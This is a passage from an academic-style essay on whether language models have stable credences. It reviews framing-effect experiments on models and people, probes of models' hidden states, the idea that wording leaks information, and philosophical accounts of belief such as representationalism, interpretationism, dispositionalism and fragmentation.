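The results in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) are harder to interpret. Elkins and Chun gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, including one about a repairman who could rob a store to pay for an operation that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. The models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Agreeing with the first statement or disagreeing with the second counted as endorsing the robbery. Across all the dilemmas, four small open-weight models endorsed the act 24% of the time with "should" and 77% of the time with "should not".

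These figures mean that the models agreed with 24% of the "should" statements and 23% of the "should not" statements, and disagreed with about three quarters of each. A general lean towards answering "disagree", or a failure to process the word "not", would produce this apparent reversal of judgement without any change of view about the act.

Human coders then read 198 of the responses, including the models' explanations. Of the 102 responses that the simple count had treated as endorsements, 39 (38%) were not, and the coders judged that the model opposed the act in 25 of those. In 13% of the coded responses, the explanation contradicted the decision. Adjusted for how Elkins and Chun chose the sample, the rate of genuine endorsement across all 16 models was 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not". That supports the distortion view, because the explanations varied less than the one-word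 decisions. But the models had to state the decision before the explanation, so a defender of the no-credence view can say that the models made up the explanation afterwards.

Other results favour the no-credence view. With "should not", US commercial models' endorsement of the robbery rose from 40% to 98%, but commercial models' endorsement in the medical dilemmas fell from 41% to 7%. A constant lean towards one answer would push every case in the same direction. These figures come from the simple count and may exaggerate the changes, but a defender of the distortion view still has to explain why the direction of the change depends on the subject.

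A performance error should also shrink when the respondent takes more care. Grok 4.1's largest swing between wordings was 47 percentage points without extended reasoning and 20 with it. A companion study of 23 models, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), found that reasoning improved consistency less in other model families and sometimes reduced it.

### Information that the answers leave out

If a model has a stable estimate, its hidden states may contain traces of it. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with those of linear probes trained to recognise correct answers from the models' hidden states. The probes were more accurate on all three sets of questions. On one set of factual claims, GPT-J was right 50.4% of the time and the probe 71.0%, but on general yes-no questions the probe's advantage was less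 than one percentage point.

Much of the probes' advantage came from more accurate confidence on uncertain questions. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare outside the set of factual claims. In four of six comparisons, a weighted average of the probe and the model's answer beat the probe alone, so the answers contained information that the probe had missed. This doesn't fit the simple view that the probe reads the model's real credence and the answer is a distorted copy of it.

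Gekhman and colleagues studied three newer open-weight models with about 1,700 factual questions. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, and added the correct one if the model had not produced it. They scored each answer separately by the model's probability of writing it, by the model's probability of saying "True" when asked whether it was correct, and by a probe of the model's hidden states. They then paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculated, for each score, the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranked higher.

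For example, the Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, Gemma 2 9B had a 76% probability of writing "BMW" and about a 1% probability of writing "Volvo". The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, while the model's probability of writing each answer did so in three.

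Averaged across the models, the probe's score was 40% higher in relative terms than the best score from the model's outputs. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. These models evidently encoded facts that they rarely or never expressed.

But this doesn't show that a credence stays stable when the frame changes. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per question, so the internal score might have changed with the wording too. A score that ranks answers correctly also isn't necessarily a degree of belief, because it could put "Volvo" above "BMW" without corresponding to a probability such as 0.6 or 0.9. And a model can store a fact about a bus manufacturer during training, but it must work out the risk of a newly described patient from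 the prompt. It could retain facts reliably and still estimate the patient's risk differently in each frame.

### Whether a hidden credence can explain anything at all

Critics can object that a hidden credence and a suitable distortion could explain any set of answers. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.70 when asked about success and 0.45 when asked about failure. These answers fit a credence of 0.62 in success, with 0.08 added to the first answer and 0.07 to the second. They fit a credence of 0.50 equally well, with 0.20 added to the first answer and 0.05 subtracted from the second. If the defender can choose a new distortion for every answer, no answers could count against the view.

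A preference for simple explanations is not enough to solve the problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes a similar problem with preferences, because an irrational agent's choices could reflect unusual wants or a poor way of pursuing ordinary ones. The distortion must therefore be simple, constant across cases, and measurable independently of the answers it is supposed to explain. With the ten patients, a researcher could estimate the two cut-offs from five of them, ask the model separately for the other five patients' probabilities of disease, and predict whose recommendations will change, a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

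Huang ran a test of this kind on Claude Haiku 4.5. He took the values of m and s from the original dilemmas, obtained the model's ratings for ten new ones, and fixed his predictions before looking at any yes-no answers. He predicted an average effect of −0.44 for the word and observed −0.49. For position, he predicted −0.37 and observed −0.32. But his predictions for individual dilemmas correlated only weakly with the results, at 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position. For position, assuming that the old average would hold gave a better prediction than the formula. The test therefore supports a fairly constant average lean more than it supports Huang's account of how the lean affects each judgement.

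Another of Huang's results casts doubt on whether the distortion is constant. GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning, showed almost no lean in ordinary yes-no questions, but when the letters A and B stood for "yes" and "no", it leaned towards whichever letter meant "yes", with an effect of +0.42. Huang then replaced the "approve" and "oppose" questions with questions about two opposite actions. The effect in the lettered version fell to +0.13, which he could not distinguish from zero, while the yes-no version now showed a lean of −0.29 towards the word "no". The stance he inferred from the balanced answers barely changed, from −0.16 to −0.11. The stance was steadier than the bias, which fits the distortion view, but the bias measured with one kind of question did not predict the bias with another.

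### Results that would refute it

The distortion view would be less plausible if the ranking of cases changed more between frames than between repeated runs of the same prompt. If loss wording led a model to treat the patient at 0.12 but not the patient at 0.41, no single cut-off could explain both decisions. The view would also be less plausible if clear cases shifted more than borderline ones, or if a bias estimated from some cases regularly mispredicted the size or direction of the shift in others.

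Some results would count against this view by showing that the frame acts earlier, before the model turns its credence into an answer. If separately elicited probabilities rose and fell with the model's recommendations, the simplest explanation would be that the wording had changed the credence itself. If a gap between the answers under two framings disappeared once the prompt stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure, the wording had probably affected how the model read the facts.

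## The view that frames carry information

The no-credence and distortion views both assume that "60% likely to work" and "40% likely to fail" give a listener the same information. Sher and McKenzie question this assumption in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006). The two descriptions are logically equivalent, since neither can be true without the other. But Sher and McKenzie argue that a rational listener must treat them alike only if they are also information equivalent, meaning that the speaker's choice between them gives no clue relevant to the decision. Speakers rarely choose their words at random, so the wording is often a clue, and a listener who responds to it may still have stable beliefs.

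### What a speaker's wording reveals

A listener who is told that a treatment works 60% of the time also learns that the speaker described it that way. As Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing effects and rationality*, "the speaker said A" is not equivalent to "the speaker said B" even when A and B are equivalent.

In one experiment, participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. Both dice were secretly weighted. When black came up exactly three times, 83% of those with one black side described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those with five. Three black rolls out of six is a lot for a die with one black side, and people tend to mention whatever is more common than they expected.

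Listeners pick up on this habit. Sher and McKenzie gave participants a full cup and an empty one, and asked them to pour half the water into the empty cup and then put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Participants chose the cup that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty one. Wording can also reveal a speaker's opinion. In another experiment, participants read about a research team that was presented as either brilliant or hopeless, with the same success rate in both cases, and described its record to a supervisor. They were much more likely to describe the brilliant team by its rate of success than the hopeless one.

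*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2017 test by Leong and colleagues of whether these inferences cause framing effects. One group of participants read that a basketball player "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots, then guessed how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" guessed lower. The experimenters passed each guess to a new participant, along with the player's full record of 40% made and 60% missed. These new participants valued the player more highly when the guess came from someone who had read "made", although they had not seen the one-sided description.

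In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect for the player, but the usual effect for a medical treatment. This is hard to explain if "missed" simply brings bad things to mind, because the word should do that for experts too. It makes sense if experts already know how well players usually shoot and don't need to infer it from the wording.

### A Bayesian example

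Suppose speakers use failure wording 70% of the time when a result is worse than expected and 30% of the time when it is better. A listener who considers the two equally likely hears failure wording. By Bayes' theorem, the listener's credence that the result is worse than expected should become

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.70.

If success wording is the only alternative, hearing it should lower that credence to 0.30.

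When the speaker states the exact probability, there is less to infer. A listener who trusts the figure should have a credence of 0.60 that the treatment will work under either wording. But the figure doesn't reveal whether 60% is good for this illness, or whether the speaker favours the treatment. Say the usual treatment works for either 50% or 70% of patients, and the listener initially considers these equally likely. The new treatment is worse than expected if the true figure is 70%. The listener's estimate for the usual treatment is then

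after failure wording: 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64%

after success wording: 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50% = 56%.

The listener should therefore choose the usual treatment after failure wording and the new one after success wording, even though their credence that the new treatment will work is 0.60 in both cases. An observer who asked only about the new treatment might conclude that the frame had distorted the decision, when the listener had reasonably changed their credence about the usual treatment.

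This explanation has limits. If the prompt also says how well the usual treatment works, the wording can reveal only the speaker's attitude. If the prompt states a 60% success rate but a model still gives different probabilities of success under the two wordings, leakage could justify the difference only if there were reason to doubt that the 60% figure applied to the patient.

### The sure option and the gamble

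Leakage is harder to apply to the 600-lives problem, where the same frame covers both options. The frame would have to hint at one option over the other, and McKenzie and colleagues know of nobody who has shown that it does. In a preliminary experiment, Sher and McKenzie showed participants full descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described that option in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. However, whichever option they preferred, participants tended to describe the gamble in terms of both lives saved and lives lost, which the standard versions of the problem do not do. Sher and McKenzie write that "we do not know" whether leakage matters in such problems.

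The psychologist David Mandel argued instead, in *Do framing effects reveal irrational choice?* (2014), that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the sure option saves 200 or more people in the gain version and 200 or fewer in the loss version, so it is reasonable to prefer it only in the gain version. In one of Mandel's experiments, when the description gave only part of the outcome, 64% of participants said they read the number as "at least" and 30% as exact.

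If the "at least" reading causes the effect, adding "exactly" should remove it. *Exactly* (Simmons and Nelson, 2013) reports that in Mandel's own test, 58% chose the sure option in gain wording and 26% in loss wording, compared with 59% and 43% when "exactly" was added. The framing gap fell from 32 percentage points to 16, but with only about 38 people per version, the reduction was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson repeated the test with about 98 people per version and found a strong effect despite "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who uses "exactly" when he runs the problem in class, found 63% and 25% among 250 students. Mandel published a reply to the replication. The "at least" reading may affect some people's choices, but it probably doesn't account for the whole effect. McKenzie and colleagues also find that reading implausible for gambles over money, which produce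 similar reversals.

The original problem also describes its options unevenly. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the 400 who will not, while the gamble's description gives both outcomes. Kühberger found in 1995 that the framing effect disappeared when he stated both parts of the sure option, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". Prospect theory doesn't predict this. It assigns a value of zero to an outcome in which nothing is gained or lost, and *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021) notes that stating such an outcome adds nothing to an option's total.

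Later experiments found that the missing halves explain only part of the effect. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested 81 pairs of gain and loss descriptions that stated the good half of an outcome, the bad half or both. The choice of halves accounted for much of the variation in people's preferences, but a considerable framing effect remained even when both options were complete, although only 97 participants saw those versions. A replication with 1,697 people, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, also found a framing effect among the 477 who chose between complete options.

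### When a person's values don't settle the choice

Description invariance also assumes that one option is best for the person choosing. McKenzie and colleagues argue that people's values are often too imprecise to single out a best option. Imagine a patient who thinks one point of safety is worth somewhere between two and three points of comfort. A treatment that scores 5 for safety and 5 for comfort is better for this patient than one that scores 4 and 6, because the second gives up a point of safety for only one point of comfort. But if the alternative scores 4 and 7.5, the patient's values don't determine which is better, since 2.5 extra points of comfort may or may not make up for the lost safety. If the patient picks one of these two treatments under one description and the other under another, neither choice is a mistake.

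The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes a related argument about conflicting values in *Frame It Again* (2020). McKenzie and colleagues illustrate such conflicts with Sartre's student, who must choose between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother. Bermúdez argues that a rational person facing such a conflict should be able to frame the problem in each way and compare what the frames bring out. Someone who has not resolved the conflict may therefore reasonably respond differently to different frames. The opening section of Bermúdez's 2022 article *Rational framing effects* defends only "some, but not all" framing effects. McKenzie and colleagues note that he does not use conflicting values to explain simple choices between a sure thing and a gamble.

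These arguments concern values rather than credences, so a model with no settled view of how to weigh safety against comfort could change its answer with the wording while its beliefs stay stable.

### Whether language models make these inferences

Leakage may plausibly affect language models because they learn to predict text written by people. If people mostly mention failure rates when results disappoint, discouraging words will tend to follow "40% likely to fail". A model that has learned this pattern would respond to the information in the wording, whether or not it represents a speaker who had reasons for choosing that wording. But the same training could also teach it a crude association between "fail" and bad news, which would affect its answers even when the wording carried no information.

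No study appears to have tested which of these happens, for instance by telling a model that a coin toss decided the wording, and none seems to have argued in detail that leakage explains framing effects in models. Related work leaves the question open. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (2025) treats framing as a way of changing a listener's prior belief, but it uses models to predict how people will respond and allows that the change may not be rational. Flusberg and Holmes (2024), in *Linguistic Framing in Large Language Models*, found that models showed some human framing effects but not others.

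The closest human equivalent of the coin-toss test gave mixed results. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 participants in total. Reducing the speaker's apparent freedom to choose the wording only occasionally weakened the framing effect. Making the speaker a competitor rather than a collaborator weakened it consistently, as expected if people treat a frame as advice and discount advice from a rival. People apparently think about a speaker's motives more readily than about whether the speaker had a choice. The same may be true of models, so experiments on them would benefit from varying both.

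Work on reasoning models offers indirect evidence. "Some of the patients recovered" usually suggests that not all did, but it is literally true even if all did. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that thinking before answering made most of the tested models read "some", "or" or both more literally. In DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B, thinking made the "not all" reading of "some" 50 percentage points less common. If thinking also makes models ignore what success or failure wording implies, it should shrink framing effects. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 study by Ge and colleagues that found reasoning models largely insensitive to gain and loss wording.

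This fits the leakage account, but it fits the distortion view equally well, because careful reasoning could also correct a performance error. It fits Mandel's explanation less well, because a literal reading of "200 will be saved" would allow for more than 200, just as a literal reading of "some" allows for "all". Thinking should therefore preserve or strengthen the framing effect. However, the experiments on literal reading tested words such as "some" and "or", not numbers.

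### Objections from clarification and from size

If a frame works by hinting at missing facts, supplying those facts should weaken its effect, as expertise did for the basketball player. Chandramouli and Gernand let models open up to four of seven information cards before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. Across 18 combinations of model and card limit in their balanced comparison, the framing gap was within 10 percentage points in only two. Ten still showed a framing effect, and six were inconclusive. But the models mostly opened cards about the worst case and the reliability of the estimates, and most of the added details counted against the gamble, so the cards may not have supplied the facts the wording hinted at.

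A reasonable inference should also be similar in size across similar cases. In the Bayesian example, failure wording multiplies the odds that a result is worse than expected by 7/3, and success wording multiplies them by 3/7. The odds under the two wordings differ by a factor of 49/9, or about 5.4, whatever the listener believed beforehand. A listener who starts at 0.50 ends at 0.70 or 0.30, and one who starts at 0.90 ends at about 0.95 or 0.79. The second gap is smaller in percentage points, but the factor is the same. If a model's factor were 5 for one drug and 100 for a very similar drug, no single assumption about how speakers talk could justify both.

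A defender can reply that speakers' habits vary with the subject. People usually describe a glass by how full it is, so "half empty" is a stronger hint than "half full", and McKenzie and colleagues report that listeners respond to it more strongly. But this reply can't explain why a model's answers change when only the phrasing within a frame varies. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions in law, medicine, finance and robotics, found that open models with moderate average accuracy could be almost entirely inconsistent across framings, and that rephrasing a question within the same framing could be enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. It tested models of up to 70 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first, so the most capable current models may be more consistent.

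### How the view could fail

Researchers could adapt the basketball experiment for models. Under each wording, they would ask a model how well the usual treatment works, then insert its two guesses into new prompts that state both the chance of success and the chance of failure. If the guesses did not differ, or inserting them did not reproduce the framing gap, inferences about the usual treatment would not be the cause of the gap. The wording might still convey the speaker's attitude, which would need a separate test.

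Differences between models could also count against the view. If leakage explains framing effects in models, models that are better at recognising what a wording implies should generally have larger framing gaps, unless they also have a reason to discount the implication. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in people. It studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which implies that boys set the standard. In the first experiment, participants whose judgements followed the implication had averaged 80% on a separate test of recognising such implications, compared with 70% for the rest.

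Telling a model that a coin toss decided the wording of a question would give it a reason not to treat the wording as evidence. If the model correctly explained that the toss made the wording uninformative, but its framing gap stayed the same, the wording would have to be affecting its answers in some other way.

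## What different accounts of belief require, and what would hold the belief

People who agree on how a model's answers change with the wording can still disagree about whether it has a stable credence, because they mean different things by "credence". Suppose a model reads a patient's notes, which state no probabilities. Over many separate conversations, the probability it gives that a treatment will succeed averages 0.70. The probability it gives that the treatment will fail averages 0.40, which implies 0.60 for success. Depending on the account of belief, this model has one credence, part of one, two, or none.

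### Belief as an internal representation

Representationalists hold that believing something means having an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in producing behaviour. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out the conditions such a state would have to meet in a language model.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs work badly on it. One such method pays people for forecasts. Someone who announces a probability x receives $1 − (1 − x)² if the event happens and $1 − x² if it doesn't. A person whose credence is 0.7 expects $0.79 from announcing 0.7 and only $0.75 from announcing 0.9, and in general expects the most from announcing their actual credence. A model can't receive the money and may not care about it, but researchers can read and alter its hidden states.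 Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for treating a representation in those states as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

The first standard is accuracy. What researchers decode from the representation should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, since true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model succeeds. A model can meet this standard and still be sensitive to framing. If 65% of patients like this one recover, estimates of 0.70 under one framing and 0.60 under another are equally close to the truth. But accuracy on one kind of sentence can mislead. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", so it had probably not found a general representation of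 truth.

Framing sensitivity most directly challenges the coherence standard. The decoded credences should roughly obey the rules of probability, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change its credence. For example, "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should receive the same credence. The representation should also cover combinations of claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Herrmann and Levinstein apply this standard to the representation, not to the model's answers. If the hidden states implied a credence of 0.65 under both wordings, the representation would be coherent even though the answers were not. If they implied 0.70 and 0.60, it would be less coherent, but Herrmann and Levinstein do not specify how incoherent it would have to be to stop being belief-like.

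Uniformity means that one decoding method works across different subjects. A probe that worked for infections but needed retraining for heart disease would fail this standard, and one that needed retraining when outcomes were worded as losses would raise a similar worry. Herrmann and Levinstein see uniformity as partly a practical matter, because better methods might find a common pattern where a simple probe finds several.

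The last standard is use, which requires the model to produce its output by relying on the representation as one relies on a belief. In one illustration, a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Researchers then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was using that representation. In a framing experiment, altering one internal estimate should shift the answers about success and failure in opposite directions.

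Representationalists can therefore credit a model with a stable belief even if its answers vary widely with framing, as long as the frame acts after the model has formed its estimate. They have a weaker case for doing so if the representation changes with the wording.

### Belief as whatever best predicts behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour, regardless of what is inside it. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's claim that a system whose behaviour can be predicted well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Byrne's *Interpretivism* describes a bold form of the idea, on which a subject believes exactly what an ideal interpreter would conclude it believes.

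An interpreter could attribute to the model, given the patient's notes, a credence of 0.65 in success, and add that it overestimates whichever outcome the question names by 0.05. That gives 0.65 + 0.05 = 0.70 for success and 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40 for failure. If the same small correction worked for hundreds of patients, the credence would help the interpreter predict the model's answers. If every patient and every wording needed a different correction, a list of the answers would be just as useful. So on this account, the size of a framing gap matters less than its regularity.

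A pair of answers can fit several combinations of hidden credence and bias. A representationalist would look inside the model to see which combination is right. A bold interpretationist would say there is no fact about which of two combinations is right if they are equally simple and predict everything the model would ever do equally well.

Goldstein and Lederman applied interpretationism to language models in 2025. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes their position as requiring that an interpretation predict accurately, cover a lot of behaviour and be simple enough to use. Goldstein and Lederman propose that models mostly want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also pursue goals set by the prompt. This gives an interpreter another way to explain a framing effect, since a model that hesitates after reading "40% likely to fail" may have kept the same credence but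 taken the wording as a request for caution. Smolin and Wilder compare how well a single belief predicts many decisions, which is close to a direct test of the interpretationist standard.

Interpretationists disagree about how much coherence belief requires. Donald Davidson thought that beliefs make sense only as part of a largely coherent system, which leaves less room for contradictions than Dennett's emphasis on prediction. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), uses the term "quasi-belief" for a state that an interpreter would count as a belief, leaving open whether it is a real one. He allows that models lack quasi-beliefs on subjects where they are too inconsistent, but thinks current models are consistent enough elsewhere to have many. A model could then have a quasi-belief about the capital of France and none about this patient's prospects.

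### Dispositions and in-between cases

Dispositionalists identify belief with a set of tendencies. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's version, on which believing something means tending to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. On this view, a model with a credence of 0.65 in recovery should tend to give probabilities near 0.65, accept bets on recovery at favourable odds, and recommend treatment whenever the decision threshold is clearly below 0.65.

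People often have only some of the tendencies expected of someone who holds a belief. A man may tell everyone that the ice on a lake is thick enough to walk on, and mean it, yet always take the path around the lake. Eric Schwitzgebel regards such people as in-between cases, for whom neither "he believes it" nor "he doesn't" is quite right. A model would also be an in-between case if it stated a credence of 0.65 under either wording but recommended treatment as if its credence were 0.40 whenever the question mentioned failure.

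Being in between having a belief and lacking it differs from being unsure. A credence of 0.5 can be stable, and a system can be in between having a credence of 0.95 and not having it. On Schwitzgebel's account, each added kind of instability makes the description "has a credence of 0.65" fit less well, but no particular amount of instability marks the point where the description stops applying.

Dispositionalists also disagree about which tendencies count. Schwitzgebel includes tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as a feeling of surprise when the treatment fails. On his account, a model without consciousness could be at most an in-between believer, even if rewording the question never changed its answers. Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus do not require conscious experience, so for them a model that was consistent enough could be a full believer.

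### Whether models are the right kind of thing

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, doubts that a language model can be said to have beliefs at all. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) distinguishes the bare model, which estimates what words are likely to come next, from the larger system that people chat with. Herrmann and Levinstein quote his conclusion that the bare model does not "really" know anything, because sequence prediction is all it does at a fundamental level. If he is right, a framing effect shows only that different texts have different likely continuations, and a model without framing effects wouldn't thereby have beliefs either.

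Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and they came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. In the same way, a model trained to predict medical text might come to represent which treatments work. This reply shows that a model trained for prediction could have beliefs, but not that any particular model does.

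Shanahan's distinction also allows that larger systems could have beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, which combine a model with files that record observations, goals and plans. In one simulated town, an agent with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party invited the residents and asked what activities they wanted. If such an agent wrote down "the chance of success is 65%" and consulted the note however a question was worded, the whole system's estimate could be stable even if the model's own estimate was not.

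*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) develops a more moderate alternative, thinking of a model as playing a character. A frame might then affect the answer by suggesting a different character, such as a more anxious doctor.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend attributing beliefs to models on the basis of their observable behavior. ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. Reliably answering questions suggests knowledge, and knowing something normally involves believing it. They argue that facts about next-word prediction don't undermine these observations, just as facts about neurons don't show that people lack beliefs. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe Cappelen and Dever's account of desire, in which a system has a desire if it has enough of the features typical of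 desire, such as a tendency to act to bring something about and to notice information that bears on it. A similar list for belief could include stability across wordings without making it essential, so a model could fail some framing tests and still have beliefs.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is more cautious. It treats ordinary practice as a reason to attribute belief and knowledge to models, but recommends much greater caution about consciousness. Evidence can overturn the case for belief and knowledge, and widespread, unpredictable framing effects might do so.

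### Whether the measurements track a credence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims. First, when researchers say that a model is 75% confident, they generally mean it literally, not as shorthand for some fact about its output. Second, models plausibly have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. Third, even if models have credences, current techniques may not detect them.

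Keeling and Street use "credence" to mean a real mental state that helps cause behaviour. They contrast this with an approach common in economics, where a credence is a number calculated from a person's choices, provided that those choices follow certain rules. The economists' approach allows very little sensitivity to framing. If someone strictly prefers a guaranteed outcome to a gamble under one description, but the gamble under another description of the same options, no single set of probabilities and utilities for the outcomes can make both choices best. If a credence is a real mental state, it could stay the same through such a reversal, because something else might have caused the reversal.

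On the question of existence, Keeling and Street accept that probes can use a model's hidden states to predict whether statements are true. But the probes might be detecting something other than belief. If a model wanted certain things to be true, and most of them were, a probe could succeed by detecting the desire. Even a belief-like record of what is true would not have to come in degrees.

Keeling and Street's sceptical argument considers three ways of measuring a credence. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is. Its reply is a random draw, so a single reply may not reflect whatever credence it has.

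A researcher could instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. But the count depends on settings the researcher chooses. If a model says "yes" in 70% of runs at a temperature of 1, it will say "yes" in about 84% at a temperature of 0.5, even though the model has learned nothing new. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all possible tokens. That removes the distortion but doesn't explain why the share of "yes" answers should match a credence. A person who is 70% confident that it will rain might say "yes" every time someone asks.

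The third method reads a credence directly from the probabilities of the possible answers. Suppose a model is asked whether a treatment will work, and its next token is "Yes" with probability 0.50, "Sure" with 0.10, "No" with 0.20, "Probably" with 0.12 and something irrelevant with 0.08. Taking "Yes" alone gives a credence of 0.50. Adding "Sure", which means the same, gives 0.60. The credence that the treatment will not work is then 0.20, so the two sum to 0.80 instead of 1. Rescaling gives 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. This still leaves out "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the question, and there is no obvious rule for combining a 12% chance of saying "Probably" with a 50% chance of saying "Yes".

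Keeling and Street point out that a model may give "yes" a different probability when asked whether David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club* than when asked whether it is true that he did. A rule that turns such probabilities into a credence must use one of these questions, and the choice is arbitrary. They allow that a method combining many wordings might help, but it would need its own justification.

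For Keeling and Street, framing sensitivity in elicited numbers may reflect a fault in the measurement rather than a missing credence. By the same reasoning, two elicited numbers could agree without the model having a credence. Evidence that a stated probability predicts later decisions would be more useful, because it would connect the number to the causal role a credence is supposed to have.

### Why behaviour still matters when researchers can look inside

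Because elicited numbers are hard to interpret, researchers might turn to internal evidence. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes interpreting a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of attitudes such as belief, desire and subjective probability. Friedman and Duede argue that such work must start with behaviour in varied situations, because probes alone can't rule out rival explanations.

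Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, to accept a claim is to treat it as settled for some practical purpose. A surgeon may accept that an operation will involve heavy bleeding, and order extra blood, without believing it. What people accept depends on the stakes, whereas their beliefs should depend on evidence and stay the same across contexts. A probe trained on true and false statements may respond to either. So if loss wording changed a probe's reading, the model might have lowered its credence in recovery, or it might have adopted failure as a working assumption. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change the evidence and the stakes one at a time.

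Friedman and Duede use an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Researchers had studied the fish by applying signals across the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they had missed in earlier experiments. Researchers may also be able to learn from a language model's behaviour which internal mechanism to look for.

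Cappelen and Dever go further and argue that internal evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding mental states. They imagine a module that constrains how a brain works but is not directly part of its neural circuits, so someone who recorded only neurons would never find it, however important it was. Friedman and Duede do not go this far and accept internal evidence as relevant. They also report that Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find the evidence unclear on whether models use their truth representations as beliefs.

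Herrmann and Levinstein, by contrast, doubt that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs in a model. Part of their reason in 2024 was that models did little except produce text. Models now also search the web, send emails and run code, so there is more behaviour to study. But behaviour may still not show whether a model has a higher credence or a lower cut-off, which internal evidence might settle.

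### Fragmented minds

The accounts so far require one credence per question, but some philosophers think a single mind can hold several. David Lewis gave the classic example in 1982. He had believed that Nassau Street, in Princeton, ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but different ones guided him on different occasions. When he put them together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

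Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe such a mind by listing the information available to it for each task. A person who can't think of an English word ending in "mt" may immediately confirm that "dreamt" is one. That information is available to the person for the second task but not for the first.

A model could be fragmented in the same way. A question about success might retrieve a stable credence of 0.70, while a question about failure retrieved a stable credence of 0.40. Each credence could respond properly to evidence and guide decisions within its own frame. The model's answers would be inconsistent because it had two sets of beliefs, not because it had none.

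This view makes different predictions from the no-credence view. If each frame has its own credence, "will fail", "won't work" and "will be unsuccessful" should all get about the same answer, and answers should change mainly when the question switches from failure to success. *FramingQA* found inconsistency within single framings, which is hard to reconcile with one fragment per frame, at least in the models it tested. Filbry and colleagues' results fit fragmentation better, because their models were much more consistent when related questions shared a chat. Lewis similarly corrected his map of Princeton once he considered all of it.

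The account would also become empty if a defender gave every prompt its own fragment. No set of answers could then count against it, and it would no longer differ from the claim that the model makes up its answers as it goes. A defender therefore has to keep the fragments few and say in advance which questions draw on which fragments. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes could reveal fragmentation unless researchers also observe behaviour across many contexts, since each context may bring out a different belief.

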